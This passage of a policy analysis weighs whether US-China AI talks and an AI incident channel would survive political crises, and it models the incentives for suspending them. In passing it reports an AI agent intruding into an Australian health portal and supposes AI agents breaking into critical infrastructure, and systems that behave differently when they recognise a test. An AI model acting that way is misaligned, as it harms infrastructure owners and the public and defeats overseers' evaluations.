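Ma Chun-wei, a professor at Tamkang University in Taiwan, thought both governments would set the issue aside while two more summits were due that year, but he called further arms sales "inevitable". Xi still raised Taiwan with Trump in Shenzhen, saying that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on it and avoid major setbacks in the relationship.

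### How hard a test was 2026?

The incidents of 2026 were a fairly easy test of the AI channels. None of them killed anyone or led to criminal charges against Chinese officials. Taiwan accounts for half of the closures in the longer record, but it never tested the AI channels, because Washington held back the arms sale that Beijing had warned against. Still, the disputes over chips, spying and a military AI error show that the two governments can quarrel about AI and still discuss its risks, whereas in 2014 a quarrel about hacking ended the talks on hacking.

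Frequent meetings between the two presidents also protected the talks. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026, and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A government that suspended the AI Dialogue in October would have had to explain itself to the other president within weeks. In earlier cases, channels tended to reopen around summits, and in 2026 the two countries were always either preparing for a summit or carrying out the results of one.

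Ongoing trade negotiations gave both governments another reason to avoid a fight over AI talks. Their tariff truce and China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need, were both due to expire on 10 November. The September summit extended the truce only until 10 January 2027. A plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each side was still unfinished after Shenzhen.

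Good personal relations between Trump and Xi may also have helped. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem. This is a weak guarantee for a channel that should outlast them both. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US president changed, and the new talks have not yet been through such a change.

There was also little to suspend, which is a further reason for caution. The officials had met once on AI, and the incident channel was at best newly opened. Regular meetings had not started, so Beijing could not have withheld them. It could have refused to sign the September agreement or kept AI off the agenda in Shenzhen, but it did neither. The agreement to talk therefore survived 2026. It is less certain that the talks themselves did, because the November exchange is unaccounted for and a quiet lapse would begin this way. A session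 in December or January would settle the question.

### Unofficial talks on AI

Track II talks on AI began before the official ones and have continued when relations worsened. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019 and kept it going after the closures of August 2022. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, began in October 2023, when most of the official military channels were still closed.

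Unofficial talks do not automatically take over when official ones stop. After Beijing left the official cyber working group in 2014, the unofficial Track II dialogue on cyber issues stayed idle for months.

Track II dialogues are also less independent on the Chinese side than the name suggests. Many Chinese participants work for state universities or research institutes and normally need their employer's approval to attend meetings abroad. Beijing can therefore end a dialogue without an announcement, by not letting participants travel. It has generally let the AI scientists go, which suggests that it finds the meetings useful, including when it is refusing official talks.

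## When freezing an AI channel would pay: incentives and four scenarios

The agreement to talk about AI held in 2026, when neither government had much reason to break it. Whether it would hold after a serious incident depends on what a government would gain and lose by closing the talks.

### Why governments close talks

A government may suspend talks to show that an offence matters to it. Complaints alone are not very convincing, because a government that hardly cares can make them too. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to make a signal believable. A government can use up resources at once, for example by moving troops, or it can commit itself in public so that backing down later would be embarrassing. Suspending talks does a little of both, but by this standard Beijing's suspensions have mostly been weak signals. Beijing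 has tended to suspend meetings it would hardly miss, and in 2015 it returned to talks on hacking while the charges against its officers still stood.

Governments may also refuse to talk for fear of looking weak. Oriana Skylar Mastro's *The Costs of Conversation* (2019) argues that this happens in wartime, when leaders reject peace talks for as long as they fear that the enemy will see their willingness as weakness. Wars are an imperfect guide to a dispute over a balloon, but the same fear would explain why Beijing did not want its defence minister to take a call hours after the United States shot the balloon down.

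Closing talks can also be a way to win a concession, but only if the other side wants the talks back enough to make one. The tactic also has a drawback that is easy to overlook. Tara Maller's *Diplomacy Derailed* (2010), which is about American policy, argued that a government that breaks off contact loses information about the other side and chances to influence it.

Public opinion matters even in a one-party state. Jessica Chen Weiss's *Powerful Patriots* (2014), a study of nationalist protest in China, compares Beijing's decision to let students demonstrate against the United States after the 1999 embassy bombing with its decision to prevent protests after the 2001 aircraft collision. The leadership therefore has some control over how much public anger it has to satisfy, and publishing a list of suspended talks is a safer way to satisfy it than allowing protests outside an embassy.

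Finally, a government may not want to answer for what happened, or may not want the other side to escape the consequences. According to Fortune (2023), Chinese leaders suspect that Washington uses hotlines to escape the consequences of its own provocations, in which case answering a call would help Washington do so.

### A simple rule

These motives fit into one inequality. Suspending a channel pays if

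S + pC > Ld + R

- S is the value of the signal, both abroad and at home.
- C is what a concession from the other side would be worth, and p is the chance that closing the channel produces it.
- L is what the government loses in each month without the channel, and d is the number of months it expects the closure to last.
- R is the cost of reopening, such as the embarrassment of returning with nothing to show for it.

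The wish to avoid awkward questions lowers L. If the next meeting would consist mainly of accusations, missing it is a relief, and L may even be negative for a while.

Suppose country A is considering suspending talks with country B after B sells arms to A's rival. The numbers here are invented and the units are arbitrary. The signal sent by suspending talks is worth 6 to A. A concession from B would be worth 10, but A sees only a 10 per cent chance of getting one. A loses 1 for each month without talks and expects the suspension to last nine months. It expects to lose another 2 in reopening the talks.

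| Case | S + pC | Ld + R | Suspend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides need the talks equally | 6 + 1 = 7 | 9 + 2 = 11 | No |
| B needs them more, so p rises to 0.6 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 9 + 2 = 11 | Yes |
| A needs them less, so L falls to 0.5 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 | Yes |
| Equal need, but A expects only three months of closure | 6 + 1 = 7 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Yes |

If B needs the channel more, freezing it becomes worthwhile for A, but only once p passes 0.5, five times its starting value. Halving A's own monthly loss has the same effect. In the US–China record, too, Beijing seems to have suspended channels more because it cared little about them than because it hoped for a concession, since it seldom got one.

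Summits seem to have made suspension less tempting in 2026, although the last row shows how a summit might do the opposite by promising an early and graceful way back. A closure would have put the summits themselves at risk, which raised L by more than the prospect of a quick reopening lowered d.

The rule has three weaknesses. Nobody can measure its terms. The terms also depend on one another. If Fearon is right, a closure that loses nothing also signals little, so S shrinks along with L. Finally, d is a guess, because the other side helps to decide it. When Beijing suspended its talks on hacking in May 2014, it could not have known they would stay closed for a year and a half.

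### How to read the estimates

Each likelihood below is the chance that, within three months of the trigger, one government suspends the AI Dialogue or refuses a session the other has requested. Quiet delays are left out because they are hard to tell from ordinary slowness. The ranges are judgements based on the US–China record and adjusted for what is different about AI. Someone who weighed the same cases differently could easily shift a range by ten percentage points.

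### A Taiwan crisis unrelated to AI

The closest precedent is August 2022, and Beijing would again be the side that suspends talks. The AI Dialogue resembles the climate talks that Beijing stopped then. It is civilian, Washington asked for it, and Beijing treats it as part of a stable relationship. After a visit like Pelosi's, S would be large, and the AI Dialogue would be one item on a longer list, so Beijing would lose little more by adding it.

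The AI Dialogue would probably be suspended before the AI incident channel, since suspending a dialogue makes a public point and closing a silent telephone line does not. But the evidence is mixed. Carnegie Endowment (2021) observed that in the summer of 2021 Beijing was talking to American diplomats, climate officials and trade officials but was still reluctant to reopen crisis communication channels. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson and Koh), a set of proposals from the AI policy institute IAPS, adds that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after both the 1999 bombing and the 2001 collision. The AI incident channel could fail as the Defense Telephone Link did in 2022, when Beijing cancelled related military talks and kept the line formally open but did not answer it.

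A reasonable estimate of the chance that Beijing would freeze an AI channel is 45 to 65 per cent after a crisis on the scale of 2022, and perhaps 5 to 15 per cent after a single arms sale. The second figure is lower because Washington has approved dozens of arms sales, and Beijing has closed channels, mostly military ones, over only six. A freeze might last from three months, as with the climate talks, to 18 months, the median for the 2022 measures. A shorter freeze is more likely as long as the presidents keep meeting. The record gives no basis for estimating what would happen in a blockade or a war.

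### An American indictment over an AI-enabled intrusion

The precedent here is May 2014, when Beijing left the talks on hacking over an accusation of hacking. An indictment would probably fall within the AI Dialogue's agenda. Stanciuc relays a Nikkei report that the American side planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Chinese delegates could therefore expect questions about the case at the next session, which would give them more reason to skip it.

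In the longer record, one of seven indictments or attributions closed a channel, or about 14 per cent. That rate is probably too low for this case, because in the later incidents there were no regular talks on hacking for Beijing to leave. But Beijing gained little from closing the channel in 2014, and it now has trade talks to protect. A range of 20 to 40 per cent allows for both considerations. The probability would be near the bottom of that range if the defendants were private contractors and near the top if they were serving officers.

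Beijing would suspend the AI Dialogue but might well leave the AI incident channel open, since it could deny an accusation without using the channel. The suspension would probably last six to 18 months. In 2014 the charges gave Beijing a lasting reason to stay away, and the two governments needed a new body and a summit to get around it.

### An AI agent that damages the other country's systems

There is no close precedent. The nearest is the 2023 balloon incident, in which something from one country intruded into the other, its owner called it an accident, and the facts took months to establish. The danger is more serious now. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) warns that AI agents could break into a rival's critical infrastructure, partly because of a laboratory's carelessness. She also warns that an attack could reach military or nuclear command systems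 and lead to nuclear escalation. She points out that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests Washington might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks.

An incident caused by an AI agent is the one trigger that would test the AI incident channel before the AI Dialogue. The channel would probably fail because messages came late or not at all, without anyone suspending it. If an American agent damaged a Chinese power network, Washington would first have to hear of it from the developer and then decide to admit it, and Beijing would have to believe it was an accident. If the agent were Chinese, Beijing might not want to take a call until it had its own account of what happened. The chance of no useful exchange in the first day or two is probably above 50%.

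The injured government would be the one to close the AI Dialogue. Washington would be more likely to postpone a session, as it did with Blinken's visit, and Beijing would be more likely to refuse one. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), prompted by an earlier incident with AI agents, argued that cutting American companies off from Chinese open-source AI could cause problems that become evident only during an incident. Closing the dialogue could do the same, because the injured government would lose the help of officials who might know what the agent was supposed to be doing.

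Without deaths, a 15 to 35 per cent chance of a freeze seems right, with a closure of one to five months. Blinken's visit took about four and a half months to reschedule. If people died, or if the agent had reached a military command system, the chance would rise to 40 to 70 per cent and the closure would last nine to 19 months. The longer durations rest on just two cases, the embassy bombing and the aircraft collision.

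### A new chip control

A new chip control is the least likely of these triggers to stop the AI talks. The best precedent is the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, as the presidents met as planned three days later. On 24 November, Caixin reported that Washington had added Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, to its export blacklist. By early December, neither government was known to have stopped any talks over the blacklisting.

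Beijing would be the one to suspend talks, and it would target the AI Dialogue because an emergency line has little to do with chips. But Beijing has a stronger response in its export controls on rare earths. Looser chip controls would be worth a great deal to China, so C is large, but Washington has kept them out of the AI talks from the start, so p, the chance of winning them by staying away, is small.

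The estimated chance of a closure is 5 to 15 per cent, and it would probably last one to six months, until the next round of trade talks or the next summit. If the tariff truce had also collapsed, the chance would be closer to 25 to 40 per cent.

| Trigger | Closest precedent | Who would close the talks | Goes first | Likelihood | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan crisis like that of 2022 | August 2022 | China | AI Dialogue | 45–65% | 3–18 |
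| Indictment over an AI-enabled intrusion | May 2014 | China | AI Dialogue | 20–40% | 6–18 |
| Damage by an AI agent, no deaths | February 2023 | The injured side | AI incident channel | 15–35% | 1–5 |
| Damage by an AI agent, with deaths | 1999 and 2001 | The injured side | AI incident channel | 40–70% | 9–19 |
| New chip control | November 2026 | China | AI Dialogue | 5–15% | 1–6 |

The likelihoods and months are for the AI Dialogue, including where the AI incident channel would fail first.

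### Why the AI channels may be fragile

AI overlaps with many of the issues the two governments dispute, including hacking, chips and weapons. A dispute over an AI-assisted intrusion might therefore discredit talks on AI in a way that a dispute over fishing would not. Some proposals would widen this overlap. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also from IAPS, Godek and Elmgren propose including both military and civilian cybersecurity officials in the talks. These officials would be useful participants, but including them would also give each government more reasons to suspend the talks.

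According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China have no common test for which incidents deserve a warning and have not agreed on what to do when they receive one. A technical failure could therefore be mistaken for an attack.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a Chinese commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, makes much the same complaint. It asks what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. It argues that if the two sides define these differently, they cannot coordinate on anything that follows. It also cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November.

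Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Australian health data portal would probably not have met that definition, but the Australian government was still angry to learn of it three months later. A narrow threshold may therefore keep the channel quiet and technical but exclude the cases that cause political trouble. Having no threshold is worse, because either government can treat a late warning as a cover-up, and the failure to warn then becomes a separate grievance.

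The AI talks also depend on the trade talks and on Trump and Xi themselves. The September session on AI was part of the trade talks, and Bessent said that Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Hawkins notes in *Don't Blink* that Trump wants to deal with Xi directly, whereas Xi prefers envoys to settle matters before the leaders meet. He fears that this mismatch could cause trouble that spreads between channels. He also thinks that progress can spread, as when trade talks cool a trade war or leaders' talks help the two militaries to talk. So far, the AI channels have benefited from this connection.

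### Why they may last

The best argument that an AI channel would survive a political incident is that both governments face the same danger. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes two rivals that compete hard over military AI but also worry about its effects, especially on decisions about nuclear weapons. China set out its fears of miscalculation and escalation in an official paper in 2021. Lonergan adds that Beijing sees the risks partly as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, a worry that would persist during a quarrel with Washington.

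Karson and Koh think the strongest safeguard against a government holding talks hostage is roughly equal fear on both sides. They see signs of that fear in China. Xi has warned of "technological loss of control", and a 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. According to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026), Bessent went further and said China had suddenly realised that its own open-source AI was more dangerous than it had thought. He was promoting his own proposal at the time, so his account of Beijing's thinking deserves some scepticism.

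James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings discussion in October that the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data for arms control, as reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The same article gives one reason their positions may converge. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures it cites, the best Chinese models trail their American rivals by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. As the gap narrows, it becomes more likely that either country's systems could cause the next serious incident, and the two countries' need for a way to explain one becomes more equal.

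An article in Lawfare describes a case in which Beijing might call Washington. A leading AI laboratory in a third country has trained a very capable system, which starts making money on stock markets and tries to break into critical infrastructure. China learns of it and wants to tell the US. Neither government has insulted the other and both are in danger, so Washington would have little reason to refuse the call. The AI incident channel is likely to work best in cases like this.

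Beijing also wants Washington to consult it. 玉渊谭天 argues that discussions of AI should fully include China and involve more countries. In the AI Dialogue, China sits opposite the United States as one of two leading AI powers, and it would lose that seat by leaving. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said at the October discussion that even a limited official dialogue matters because it brings a "green light from the top in China". Other Chinese institutions can then take part without worrying that the leadership will object.

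Each of these arguments raises L in the rule, but how much depends on whether the channels do anything. Fear of AI makes a working alert line valuable, but it does not make an untested one hard to give up. The pleasure of being consulted is a weaker protection, because it fades when the other side has just caused offence. Beijing suspended the climate talks even though it enjoyed a prominent role in them.

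Lonergan describes the agreement as a set of voluntary confidence-building measures, with no enforcement or verification, that would leave the balance of AI power unchanged. Either government could therefore leave without breaking a binding promise. But it would gain little leverage by leaving, since the other side would not lose anything it depended on. For now, a suspension would have little use except as a signal.

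### Would the proposed protections work?

Russia's conduct supports separating alerts from talks, since it stopped the notices it had tied to the war in Ukraine but kept sending launch notices under a separate agreement. The September text takes a first step by listing the AI Dialogue and the AI incident channel separately. Karson and Koh would allow the alert mechanism to sit within the AI Dialogue or alongside it, and placing it alongside looks clearly better. Godek and Elmgren propose a single standing body that would define risks, exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A single body would be more efficient, but one suspension could stop all four functions.

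Godek and Elmgren take the 1998 maritime safety agreement as their model and argue that the two countries can sustain a regular, narrow dialogue that is useful to both. The maritime talks have fit that description over a quarter of a century, but they also went nearly two and a half years without meeting, from December 2021 to April 2024. A working group can survive such a gap, but an alert line has to work as soon as an incident happens. Separating the line from the talks on paper is not enough, as the Defense Telephone Link showed in 2022. The alert line would need its own staff and routine so that it kept running when the talks stopped.

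**Permanent technical staff** are the best remedy for the kind of lapse that ended the Geneva talks, which depended on a few political appointees. Karson and Koh suggest civilian hosts, because military bodies are especially exposed to political shocks. The State Department would lead for the United States, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. For China, they propose the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. They hope that a notice could reach Chinese technical experts without first going up the political chain.

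That hope goes against most of what is known about how Beijing handles crises, in which even senior officers wait for political approval before they talk. Engineers might be allowed more freedom than generals, but nobody has tested this. Staff can also pass on only what they know. Al-Sayed points out that governments send nuclear notices about missiles they own, whereas private companies own the most advanced American AI, and some recent intrusions became known only because the companies reported them. She concludes that an alert line is pointless without regulation that makes developers accountable. That goes too far, since a late warning can still prevent a wrong accusation, but requiring companies to report quickly would probably help the channel more than a larger office in Washington would.

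**An agreed duty to answer.** 玉渊谭天 calls for rules on which incidents a government must report, how soon and with what information, and consequences if it does not. Karson and Koh instead want a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. The record favours them on this point, since Russia stopped sending its New START notices even though the treaty required them. Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, argues that Beijing has consistently refused American calls in crises and that only a foundation of trust can change this. He may be right, but that trust is usually missing when a crisis begins.

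A smaller duty, to acknowledge a written alert within an hour or so without having to reply to it, has better prospects. A technician could confirm receipt without conceding anything, and the sender would know that the message had arrived. Chen would keep the hotline for true emergencies, while Karson and Koh want regular exchanges to keep the AI line working. Regular exchanges are safer for written alerts, because every message on a line used only for emergencies becomes a political event. Chan's idea of "selective sharing", starting with limited information on incidents that are already public, would supply some routine traffic. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who took part in the October discussion with Chan, suggested exchanges on how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test.

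Karson and Koh would also keep attribution out of the channel and handle clearly hostile, state-directed incidents elsewhere. This rule would have protected a technical line in 2014. But in the first hours nobody may know whether an intrusion is an accident or an attack, so the rule works only if a government can send an alert without saying which it is.

**An unofficial fallback.** Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of unofficial talks with laying the groundwork for the presidents' 2024 statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Brookings has a stake in that claim because it helped run the talks, but the sequence of events fits. Such talks can preserve definitions and personal contacts during a suspension, but they can't deliver an alert with a government's authority, which is why Chan insists that the official track matters.

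Cooperation could also take other routes. According to 玉渊谭天, California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested that his state could begin cooperating with China before Washington did. Before the September talks, Nikkei reported an American plan to ask laboratories in both countries to share information on threats, which would at least put the people who have that information in contact.

For an urgent message, though, Beijing would probably look for a government. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), a contributor named Zhao says that when China is genuinely worried about escalation, it prefers private, direct contact and often turns to third parties if no direct line exists. It did so in the early 1970s, before it had formal talks with the United States. A third government trusted by both sides that has agreed in advance to pass on AI alerts might therefore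 be a better backup than a group of scholars, though relaying a warning this way would add hours when it may already be late.
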